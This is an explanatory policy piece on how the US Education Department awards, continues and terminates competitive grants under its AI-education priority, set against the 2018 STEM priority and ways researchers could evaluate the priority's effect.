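| Political review | A senior appointee | Law, the President's policies and the national interest |
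| Award | The Secretary of Education, though the Labor Department issues some awards | Ranking, past performance and available money |
| Each later year | The Secretary | Progress, reports, eligibility, finances and the government's "best interest" |
| Closing | Department staff | Final reports and allowable costs |

### Reviewers advise, appointees decide

After peer reviewers score the applications, a senior political appointee must review competitive awards before the agency makes them. Executive Order 14332, which President Trump signed on August 7, 2025, requires this of each agency. Appointees must use their own judgment and treat the peer reviewers' recommendations as advice. Awards must also advance the President's policies where relevant.

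This review probably helps AI projects for now, because the President has made AI education a priority. But the appointee judges the whole application. If the university planned to reserve training places for teachers of particular races, including AI lessons wouldn't prevent the application from being rejected.

One argument for the appointee's role is democratic, since voters elect the President and not the reviewers. But applicants can't easily predict the result, because there is no published scale for judging the national interest like the reviewers' published criteria, which carry a fixed number of points.

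If the university wins, it receives an award notice with a budget, dates and conditions. It withdraws money from the $3.5 million grant as costs arise. For future grants, the executive order directs agencies to require a written explanation for each withdrawal.

### The yearly decision and the closing

To receive money for a later year, a grantee must meet five conditions, which the U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department General Administrative Regulations* (2026), a set of proposed rules, would keep. It must:

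- make substantial progress towards its goals and targets, or get approval for changes that would let it reach them
- file its reports
- remain eligible for the programme
- manage its money properly
- receive a decision from the Secretary that continuing is "in the best interest of the Federal Government"

The grantee largely controls the first four. If the university promised that 100 teachers would each teach two AI lessons by May and only 70 did, it could explain the shortfall and propose extra coaching. The fifth is much vaguer, and a grantee can fail it without doing anything wrong.

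A late decision can also harm a project. In August 2025, Education Week (2025) reported that most recipients of the competitive grants then in doubt had heard nothing about money they had expected months earlier. On September 16, the manager of one college-preparation project still didn't know whether it would have funding on October 1 (Education Week, 2025). In that position, the university would have to decide after the school year had begun whether to keep its AI coaches.

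A grantee whose project runs its full course generally has 120 days after the end date to file final reports and pay remaining bills. If the Department refuses another year of funding, it may give the grantee extra time, but no extra money, to close the project in an orderly way. If the Department terminates the grant, the grantee can usually still claim costs it had properly committed to beforehand, but it must normally cover any new commitments itself.

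### The grants that ended in 2025

*Trump Slashed Billions for Education in 2025* (Lieberman, 2026) counted more than 760 Education Department grants, worth over $2 billion in total, that the administration ended early. The true number is probably higher, because no central list exists. The Department terminated some grants outright and "discontinued" others, meaning it refused to pay for the next year.

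The cuts fell heavily on teacher training, which is also where the executive order on AI education first told the Department to favour AI:

| Programme | Grants ended | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Effective Educator Development (SEED) | 31, all that were running | $13.1 million |
| Teacher Quality Partnership | 72, nearly all | $448.9 million |
| Teacher and School Leader Incentive | 29, nearly all | $112.1 million |
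| Training for teachers of English learners | 28 of more than 100 | At least $25 million |
| Javits gifted education | 6 of about 20 | $8.2 million |
| School mental health, two programmes | 223 of 339 | About $270 million |

Stephanie Cross, a professor at Georgia State University, learned that a grant had been terminated, effective immediately, from an email she opened after 10 p.m. on February 10, 2025. Lieberman (2026) reports in *Trump Cut Their Education Grants. Here's What Happened Next* that she then had to call 23 university employees whose salaries depended on the grant.

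The administration said it was cutting programmes it believed promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "gender ideology". In some programmes it gave the money to new grantees with different aims. For example, Lieberman found that the administration discontinued 19 of about 30 history and civics grants and used the money for new civics projects.

### What the courts decided

In April 2025, the Supreme Court let the Department keep withholding money from teacher-training grants it had terminated while a lawsuit continued. The majority thought the claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. The Court did not decide whether the terminations were legal, but its ruling made it harder for grantees to get their funding restored quickly.

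Grantees and states have done better in court since. In autumn 2025, a federal judge in Seattle ruled against the Department in a case about five-year grants for school mental health. According to Education Week (2026), the judge found the Department's notices invalid because they didn't explain why each grant was ending and because the Department hadn't told grantees about its new funding priorities.

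In July 2026, another federal judge ruled that officials can't use a shift in political priorities as grounds to revoke existing grants, Higher Ed Dive reported. Twenty-one state attorneys general and three governors had brought the case. The case matters for AI projects because it concerns the general power to end grants, not just one programme.

On September 17, 2026, a federal judge struck down the 2025 anti-DEI directive behind the teacher-training cuts and held that the Department had unlawfully cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars in grants (Merod, 2026, *Judge vacates anti-DEI directive that led to teacher training grant cuts*). The ruling came 19 months after the email to Georgia State. By the time a university wins such a case, its staff may have found other jobs and the teachers it was training may have moved on.

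Some grantees got their funding back sooner, when court orders led the Department to reinstate all 19 terminated Comprehensive Centers grants, worth $167.6 million, and two of the four terminated grants for centres that advise on school desegregation.

### Quieter methods in 2026

Lieberman (2026) reported on September 30, in *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants*, that the abrupt cancellations had slowed, but that the Department was now using procedures that led to fewer new grants and less stability for grantees. It hadn't opened a competition for its Native Hawaiian education programme. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii got Secretary McMahon to promise existing grantees additional money instead.

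In late September, the White House also announced that it would let $810 million approved by Congress expire at the end of the fiscal year, including nearly $100 million for education. This manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, leaves Congress too little time to respond before the money lapses. Lieberman (2026), in *Trump, Bucking Congress Yet Again, Cancels $100 Million for Education*, reports that the cuts affected programmes for migrant farmworkers and college language teaching.

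### Frontloading

In fiscal 2026, the Department also made much wider use of frontloading, which means paying for several years of a project out of one year's budget.

A SEED grant of $3.5 million over three years costs about $1.17 million a year. With SEED's $90 million, the Department could start 77 such projects if it paid for one year at a time, but only 25 if it frontloaded the grants, paying for all three years at once. Its forecast of 25 to 30 awards suggests that it planned to frontload them.

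The next table assumes that Congress provides $90 million every year and that the programme has no older grants to support.

| Year | New projects, yearly payment | Projects running | New projects, frontloading | Projects running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | 77 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 77 | 25 | 75 |

Yearly payment and frontloading start about the same number of projects over three years. In that time, projects complete 231 years of work under yearly payment and 150 under frontloading. The rest of the frontloaded money is set aside for later years of the projects. Frontloading therefore delays help more than it permanently reduces it, provided Congress keeps funding the programme and the Department lets the projects finish.

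Two Democratic senators, Patty Murray and Tammy Baldwin, objected to frontloading in a letter to McMahon on October 13, 2026. They calculated that it had kept about $630 million from new recipients in roughly 35 programmes, and that the Department could otherwise have made "well over 1,000 additional grants" that year. The Department has committed this money to the later years of the projects it chose, though Murray's *Murray, Baldwin Call on Education Department to Abandon its Latest Tactic* (2026) describes it as withheld. The senators also feared that the Department would frontload grants, terminate them and take back the remaining money.

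The senators' best example is a programme that provides childcare for low-income student parents. The Department had projected 148 awards but made 40, worth $71.4 million in total, according to Blake (2026), in *Democratic Senators Criticize ED for Front-Loading Grants*. The 40 awards averaged about $1.8 million each, while 148 awards would have averaged about $480,000 from the same money. The drop in the number of awards is roughly what one would expect from paying for almost four years at once. Madison College in Wisconsin, which had held a grant since fiscal 2022, reapplied and lost, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Baldwin, Murray Call on Education Department to Abandon Latest Tactic*. It might have lost anyway, but its chances were much worse with 40 awards than with 148.

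The Department defended frontloading in its August proposal, arguing that it already has the authority to frontload and that a new section of its regulations would clarify how it may do so and what grantees must do in return. This defense addresses whether frontloading is legal, but not the complaint that it reaches fewer students now.

A better argument for frontloading is that it protects projects from future budget cuts. If Congress closed SEED after one year, 25 frontloaded projects could still finish, while 77 projects on yearly payments would lose two-thirds of their money. The AI grants that colleges won in January 2026 already have this protection.

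The proposed rules would weaken that advantage. Frontloading would still protect the university from funding decisions by Congress, but the Department could keep it from using the money. A grantee could withdraw only the amount budgeted for the current year without special approval. It would also have to meet the yearly conditions, including the one about the government's best interest, before using money the Department had already set aside for it.

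### The proposals to make grants easier to end

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed rewriting the government-wide grant rules. The changes follow the August 2025 executive order, which requires all competitive grants to allow termination "for convenience", according to the California Department of Education's *The Federal Update*. *Big Changes to Federal Grants Are Coming* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that the proposal would also restrict funded work that clashes with the administration's positions and give political appointees new powers. In July, the American Council on Education (ACE) and more than 60 other higher education associations asked OMB to withdraw the proposal. They fear it would move decisions away from merit-based review, according to ACE's *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal*.

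The U.S. Department of Education published its own proposal on August 24, 2026. It would change a grantee's position in several ways:

- The Secretary could end a grant for convenience, without showing that the grantee had broken a rule or missed a target.
- The Department would no longer have to put running projects ahead of new ones when it divides a programme's money.
- In deciding whether to continue a grant, officials could consider any relevant information, including the original application, and not just the grantee's performance.
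- The Department could pay in instalments or delay a payment, and could take back money it thought a grantee didn't need that year.
- A grantee that lost its next year of funding could ask the Department to reconsider, but one whose funding the Department merely reduced would have no such right.

The Department argues that termination for convenience resembles a power it already has. Existing rules let agencies end a grant, where the law allows, if it no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". But grantees dispute how far that power extends, and the July 2026 ruling rejected its use when political priorities change. Termination for convenience would let the Department end a grant without relying on the disputed power.

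The Department also compares grants with federal contracts, which agencies have long been able to end for convenience. The comparison is incomplete because a company that loses a contract this way can generally claim the cost of its work so far and of winding it up. The proposal itself provides no equivalent settlement, though the general grant rules cover some earlier commitments. In *Education Department proposal would make it easier to end grants* (Modan, 2026), experts called the term broad, vague and unusual for competitive grants.

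The public benefits when the Department can stop a failing project, but existing rules already let it do so when a grantee breaks the terms or makes too little progress. The new power would matter most for projects that are doing what they promised. The Department estimated that its termination changes were "unlikely to generate any quantifiable costs", which is hard to reconcile with the 23 salaries at Georgia State.

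The Department received more than 5,500 comments (Quinn, 2026, *Higher Ed Groups Bash ED Proposal to Allow More Grant Terminations*). Both proposals were still pending in mid-October. The Department has said it intends to finalise its own in late 2026, so a new grantee should check which version of the rules its award notice refers to.

### When the AI priority changes

The AI priority will probably change before many of the projects chosen partly because of it end. The next president takes office in January 2029. Three-year SEED grants from the 2026 competition would run until about autumn 2029, the first college AI grants until around the end of that year, and five-year Strengthening Institutions grants until 2031.

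If a future Secretary replaced the AI priority, the change would affect new competitions but wouldn't alter existing grant agreements. The university could continue its AI lessons under the application the Department had approved.

In practice, a new administration could also decide that continuing the project was no longer in the government's best interest. It could issue a new executive order on AI in schools, which competitive grantees would have to follow under the Department's existing rules. If the rules proposed by the current, pro-AI administration take effect, a more sceptical successor could cancel AI projects more easily by ending their grants for convenience.

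The risk depends on how much of the project involves AI. The university's project is mainly about teaching maths, so it could ask to replace the AI sessions with more statistics, as long as the change didn't alter the project's scope or objectives. A college whose whole grant pays for an AI tutor wouldn't have that option.

Good results wouldn't necessarily protect either of them. In 2025 the Department ended all 31 SEED grants, and it is unlikely that every one of those projects was failing. A grantee can still improve its chances in the yearly review and limit the damage if the money stops:

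- It should set targets that it can count every year and keep the proof, such as attendance records and copies of the lessons. This also gives it something to show a court if the Department later claims that the project made no progress.
- It should spend on schedule or explain the delay in writing. If privacy checks on an AI tool left $200,000 unspent, the Department could cut the university's next payment from about $1.17 million to $970,000 unless the university showed that it still needed the money.
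- It should license AI tools for one year at a time, with a right to leave if federal funding ends. A three-year contract could leave the university paying for software after it has let the coaches go.
- It should finish something useful each year. If the first group of teachers publishes its AI lessons by June, other schools can use them even if the second year never happens.
- It should read every new award notice before accepting the money. In 2025, some organisations had to agree to terms that gave the administration more freedom to cancel without warning, Education Week reported.
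- It should decide in advance who would pay staff during a gap. The university's own contribution of about $389,000 a year could keep a few coaches working for some months, but only if it has agreed to spend the money that way.

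## How to tell whether the priority changes what schools do

Grantees count their own results each year, but the totals won't show whether the AI priority made a difference. AI is spreading through schools without federal help, so some grantees would have trained teachers to use it anyway. The useful comparison is with what would have happened without the priority, which becomes harder to establish at each step from the grant application to the effect on pupils.

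| Step | Sign of success | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More applicants propose AI than in similar competitions with no AI bonus | Interest in AI is rising everywhere |
| Awards | AI projects win that would have lost without the bonus | Strong applicants win with or without it |
| New projects | Winners carry out their AI plans and losers drop theirs | Losers may find other money |
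| Teachers | More teachers are giving AI lessons a year later | Attendance lists include people who change nothing |
| Pupils | Pupils outperform a comparison group on tasks without the tool | Scores earned with AI's help |

The Department could check the first step now, using applications it already has. In spring 2026 it opened two teacher-training competitions three weeks apart. SEED offered up to 5 bonus points for AI, and the Teacher Quality Partnership offered none. Suppose the share of applications that include AI has risen from 20 to 70 percent in SEED since its previous round, and from 15 to 30 percent in the Teacher Quality Partnership. A general rise in interest would explain about 15 percentage points of SEED's increase, and the bonus might explain the other 35. The comparison is rough because the two programmes attract different applicants.

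The same count would be useless for the first AI grants to colleges, because every applicant for them had to propose an AI project.

### Old projects in new words

Applicants can also win AI points by relabelling an existing project. A college that called its maths software "adaptive" in a 2022 application might call the same software "AI-driven" in 2026. The new description may be accurate, since the legal definition of AI covers a lot of older software, but the priority would have changed only the wording of the application.

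Comparing an applicant's old and new applications should show whether it has relabelled an existing project as AI. If the staff, training hours and suppliers are the same, the project probably is too. The budget can also help, because new AI training costs money. If a future Secretary drops the priority and applicants stop mentioning AI but continue the same activities, the priority mostly changed the wording of applications.

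Some colleges may apply for grants to start teaching about AI when they already do. Most teacher education programmes offer at least some instruction on AI, according to a survey reported in *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026). A grant to add AI to one of these programmes could pay for a much better course or for the one it already offers.

Total AI spending is just as easy to inflate. If all 25 winners of a $90 million SEED competition claimed the AI priority, the Department could announce $90 million for AI projects. But if each winner spent $112,500 of its grant on AI, as the university in the earlier example would, they would spend only about $2.8 million on AI in total.

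### The computer science priority of 2018

The Department has used grant priorities in a similar way before. On September 25, 2017, President Trump told the Secretary of Education to make science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) a priority in grants, with a particular focus on computer science. The White House's *Increasing Access to High-Quality Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Education* (2017) set a goal of spending at least $200 million a year. The Secretary had to report to the White House budget office every year on how the Department had spent the money and whether the spending had widened access to STEM education.

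Wolfe (2017) pointed out in *Trump Orders Education Department to Prioritize STEM & Computer Science Activities* that the $200 million was to come from existing grant funds, and that the President's budget proposed closing several of the Department's STEM programmes. The goal covered roughly 5 percent of the about $4 billion a year the Department was then awarding in competitive grants. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *DeVos touts school choice, STEM for $4B in grants*, the education analyst Chad Aldeman called the Department's proposed priorities "a little nudge."

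The U.S. Department of Education published the final STEM priority in March 2018. It covered projects to improve results in science, technology, engineering, maths or computer science, so a maths project qualified even if pupils didn't use computers. The Secretary could require something narrower, such as training computer science teachers.

For fiscal 2018 the Department announced that it had beaten the goal, with $279 million in STEM grants. The Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Department will continue to focus on plugging "leaks" in the STEM education pipeline* (2018) reprinted the breakdown:

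| Programme | STEM grants counted |
|---|---|
| GEAR UP, which prepares low-income pupils for college | $128.4 million |
| Education Innovation and Research | $66.8 million |
| SEED teacher training | $28.2 million |
| Innovative Approaches to Literacy | $26.7 million |
| Teacher Quality Partnership | $16.4 million |
| Four smaller items | $12.5 million |

More than half of the total came from a college-preparation programme and a literacy programme. Some of those projects may have included a lot of science or maths, but the announcement gave no figures for this. Even if every dollar in the other rows paid for STEM, the Department would have reached the $200 million only if about half of the college-preparation and literacy money did too.

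The Department's lists later became broader still. Its web page *YOU Belong in STEM* gives examples of fiscal 2020 grants that "can support STEM", totalling about $763 million. They include $151.2 million for the TRIO programmes for disadvantaged students and $300,000 for Braille training. The Department doesn't claim that all of this money went to STEM, but the page doesn't show how much did. The problem extends beyond the Department. Official inventories have counted anywhere from 105 to 254 federal STEM education programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Education*.

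The innovation programme has the clearest record, but Congress was also directing its money to STEM. At least 11 of the programme's 18 winners in 2018 had some STEM element, according to Klein's *Betsy DeVos Steers Federal Grant for 'Innovation' to STEM Programs* (2018). Congress had ordered the Department to spend at least $50 million of that year's innovation money on STEM. The American Institute of Physics reported that Congress raised the minimum to $60 million for fiscal 2019 and specified that STEM included computer science. The Department awarded about $78 million for STEM that year, and over 85 percent of those projects had a specific computer science focus, according to THE Journal's *ED Awards $78M in STEM Grants* (2019).

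The Department therefore exceeded Congress's minimum by about $17 million in the first year and $18 million in the second. The priority can plausibly account for no more than that extra money in this programme, and some of it would probably have gone to maths and science projects anyway. The computer science figure is stronger evidence of an effect. The administration's emphasis probably changed what applicants proposed, because a broad STEM requirement doesn't by itself explain why nearly all the projects included computer science.

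Nobody appears to have published an independent study of whether the department's earlier computer science priority led more schools to offer the subject or more pupils to learn it. A GAO report on how federal agencies assess their STEM programmes came out in March 2018, too early to cover the priority's effects. The Biden administration replaced the priority in January 2022 with a broader set of priorities that mentioned STEM coursework in one part.

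This was a missed opportunity, because researchers could have tracked changes in the figures the White House started with. In 2017 it reported that 60 percent of high schools offered no computer programming and that only 30 percent of rural high school students had access to a computer science class. Researchers would still have needed careful study to explain even a large improvement, since states and companies were promoting computer science at the same time.

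### What carries over to AI

The AI priority also redirects existing money, and its text is just as broad. The Department will again be tempted to count whole grants as AI spending. The 2018 record suggests that applicants respond to an administration's interests, at least in what they write in their applications.

Most of the differences from the 2018 priority make the AI priority harder to judge. It has no spending goal and no yearly report on whether it worked. Parts of the 2018 priority called for teaching methods or teacher training backed by research, while the AI priority leaves evidence requirements to each competition. A computer science course is also easier to count than an AI lesson inside a history class.

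The priority's effect is also harder to see because teachers and pupils had taken up AI before the Department finished writing it. In 2017, by contrast, most high schools lacked a programming course, so a new one was a visible change.

### What schools were already doing

The most useful baseline is the EdWeek Research Center's series of national surveys on teacher training. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports these results:

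| Teachers' training on AI | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 42% |
| Several sessions | 14% | 22% |
| Ongoing | 5% | 9% |

In October 2024, almost 60 percent had received no training. The share with some training was therefore growing quickly before the AI priority took effect, so a further rise in 2027 wouldn't show that the priority had worked.

The surveys are less clear about how many teachers use AI. Gallup found that 59 percent of educators used AI tools last year, according to *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026). Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a July survey that IBM paid for, found that 84 percent had experience using them. The Center for Democracy and Technology had already found 85 percent among teachers in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't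 Caught Up* (2026). These surveys asked different people different questions, so the differences between their results don't show whether use has changed. The EdWeek centre repeats its own survey, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November that the centre had found use steady over the past year.

There seems to be no reliable national count of schools that teach AI as a subject. The nearest figure for 2026 is Morning Consult's finding that 24 percent of educators, and 37 percent of those in middle schools, see AI literacy as a formal expectation of their job. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026) reports data from spring 2025 suggesting that teaching lagged well behind use. In those data, 35 percent of district leaders said their schools trained students to use AI, and over 80 percent of students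 said their teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), a national survey of school principals, found that AI had spread largely as a productivity aid. Students mainly used it for homework help and writing, and educators for lesson planning and administrative tasks. Training often has the same focus. A Connecticut principal told Heubeck that it had been harder to move teachers from using AI as an "efficiency tool" to using it in their teaching. The SEED bonus was for training teachers to use AI in their teaching, so it could add something that schools struggle to provide themselves.

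The federal money is small compared with these numbers. The United States has over three million public school teachers. If 30 SEED winners trained 120 teachers each in AI, they would reach 3,600, or roughly one in a thousand. Even at 1,000 teachers each, they would reach about 1 percent. A national survey of 651 teachers, the size of EdWeek's early 2026 sample, would be too small to detect either share.

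The grants could still matter in poor districts, where they are more likely to pay for training that wouldn't otherwise happen. In April 2025 Education Week reported findings from the research organisation RAND that nearly 67 percent of low-poverty districts had introduced AI training for teachers, but only 39 percent of high-poverty districts had. The Department could publish where its AI grantees work, which would help show whether the grants reach poor districts.

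### A test at the award line

Researchers could measure what a grant achieves by comparing applicants that barely won with applicants that barely lost. If the cut-off was 104, a college that scored 104.3 got the money and one that scored 103.7 did not, though the two are probably much alike. If the two groups' results later differ, the grant is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

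Suppose researchers follow 16 applicants on each side of the funding cutoff, all of which proposed to train teachers to give AI lessons. A year later, 60 percent of teachers in the winners' partner schools have taught at least two such lessons, compared with 35 percent in the losers' partner schools, some of which found other training. The grants therefore added 25 percentage points, though the winners might report the full 60 percent as their achievement.

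How certain that result is depends on how much applicants vary. If their individual rates typically differ from the average by 25 points, the plausible range for the grants' effect runs from about 7 to 43 points. That is enough to conclude that the grants helped, but not by how much. Smaller effects need far more applicants:

| Result measured | Effect to detect | Typical variation between applicants | Applicants needed on each side |
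|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers giving AI lessons | 25 points | 25 points | 16 |
| Teachers giving AI lessons | 10 points | 25 points | About 100 |
| Pupils' test scores | 0.05 standard deviations | 0.2 standard deviations | About 250 |

These figures give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size, assuming that applicants near the cutoff score are as similar as if a lottery had divided them. If researchers must adjust for higher-scoring applicants tending to do better anyway, they need roughly three times as many applicants.

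One SEED competition is too small for most of these studies. A sample of 16 winners would include more than half of the 25 to 30, and many of them would not be close to the funding cutoff. Researchers could pool several competitions to study changes in teaching, but a study of pupils' scores would need more teacher-training grants than the Department awards over several years.

The line isn't always sharp, either. Political appointees can reject a high-scoring application, and the Department sometimes funds more applicants from the same list a year later. Researchers can allow for these exceptions, but each one weakens the comparison.

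This test would measure the effect of the grant, not of the AI bonus. Perhaps two or three projects in a single competition win because of their AI points, too few to learn much from. Comparing SEED with the Teacher Quality Partnership is a better way to judge the bonus. The award-line study could also show whether losing applicants carry out their AI plans without the grant. If most do, the Department is paying for work that would have happened anyway.

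The Department could test the training itself more cheaply by asking 25 grantees to enrol 60 teachers each and choose by lottery which half trains first. With 1,500 teachers, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 7 percentage points between the two halves in the share who give AI lessons. All grantees would need to use the same measure, which the Department would have to set in the application notice.

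### Who has the data, and who could use it

The U.S. Department of Education stated in the final notice that the AI priority contained no information collection requirements. Some commenters had asked for a framework that grantees could use to evaluate AI tools, but the Department made no change in response.

The Department has a reasonable explanation for leaving reporting rules out of the priority. When a commenter asked for them in the 2021 priorities, the Department replied in the Federal Register that supplemental priorities were "not, by design, the place" for them, because each programme sets its own. But none of SEED's performance measures mentions AI, and the college AI grantees each chose their own measures.

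The Department has every application, including those that lost, with reviewers' scores. These are the records a study would need most, but the Department generally publishes only the winners' scores. Researchers could work with confidential copies, and the Department could remove applicants' names before releasing the results.

The natural organiser for a study of this kind is the Institute of Education Sciences, the Department's research arm. Results for America's *2018 Federal Standard of Excellence* (2018) puts the institute's fiscal 2018 budget at $613.5 million. But the administration cancelled many of the institute's research contracts in February 2025 and laid off most of the institute's staff the following month. The study would take several years. Someone has to settle the measures before the competition opens, match the scores to later surveys and keep the losing applicants willing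 to answer questions. A university team could do most of that work, but it would still need Department staff to release and explain the data.

Districts are unlikely to do the missing evaluation themselves. Stanford SCALE describes them as buying AI tools with "almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working". The most realistic plan is probably for the Department to publish the AI portion of each winner's budget, set one common measure for teacher training and give outside researchers the scores.

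### A dedicated programme instead

One of two bipartisan bills on children and AI that senators introduced on May 6, 2026, would pay for AI literacy directly. It does not appear to have become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A dedicated programme would make the spending much easier to measure. If Congress provided $50 million for AI literacy, the public would know the amount and its purpose. Congress could also require a common measure and an independent evaluation, and a new Secretary couldn't redirect the money by replacing a priority. Applicants with a good AI project would no longer have to attach it to something else, such as a phonics course.

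A separate AI programme created by law would have disadvantages. The Department had a final AI priority within a year of the executive order, while a bill can be pending for years and still receive no money. A programme written around the chatbots of 2026 might also suit the tools of 2030 badly. And a separate programme can encourage schools to treat AI as an end in itself, whereas a maths grant with an AI component at least has to improve maths.

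Congress could take a middle option and reserve part of an existing programme for AI literacy, as it did for STEM. The STEM reservation guaranteed at least $50 million in 2018 without a new bureaucracy. Congress also used it to set limits, rejecting the administration's plan to devote the whole innovation programme to STEM. A similar minimum would do more to guarantee AI literacy projects than a 5-point bonus, and it would leave a clearer record.

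### The argument over the federal role

Some critics say the administration contradicts itself by rewarding schools for teaching about AI while wanting to return education to the states. The Department responds that the priority is voluntary and leaves the details to families and local educators.

This defence is legally strong, but weaker as a description of what the bonus is for, because an incentive works only by getting some applicants to choose something they otherwise wouldn't. If the priority changes nothing, it doesn't intrude on the states, but it also achieves nothing. The more it succeeds, the more the federal government will have influenced what schools teach. Poorer districts will feel this influence most, because they can least afford to turn down a grant.

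Support for federal influence also tends to depend on its purpose. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) recorded that when it replaced the Biden administration's priorities in September 2025, two commenters defended the old ones as a way to encourage equal opportunity. Many people who object to a federal bonus for AI would accept one for school diversity, and vice versa.

At its present size, the AI bonus is a mild intrusion. In the SEED competition it was worth half as much as a state official's endorsement, so states' views carried more weight than AI. An absolute priority for AI across several large programmes would be much more intrusive, particularly for colleges and districts that depend on those grants.

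The case for a federal role is much stronger in research than in choosing what to teach. A single state may have only one or two SEED grantees, too few to learn much from, while the Department can compare results across all grantees. States need that evidence to decide for themselves whether AI belongs in their classrooms, but the administration has cut back the institute best placed to provide it.
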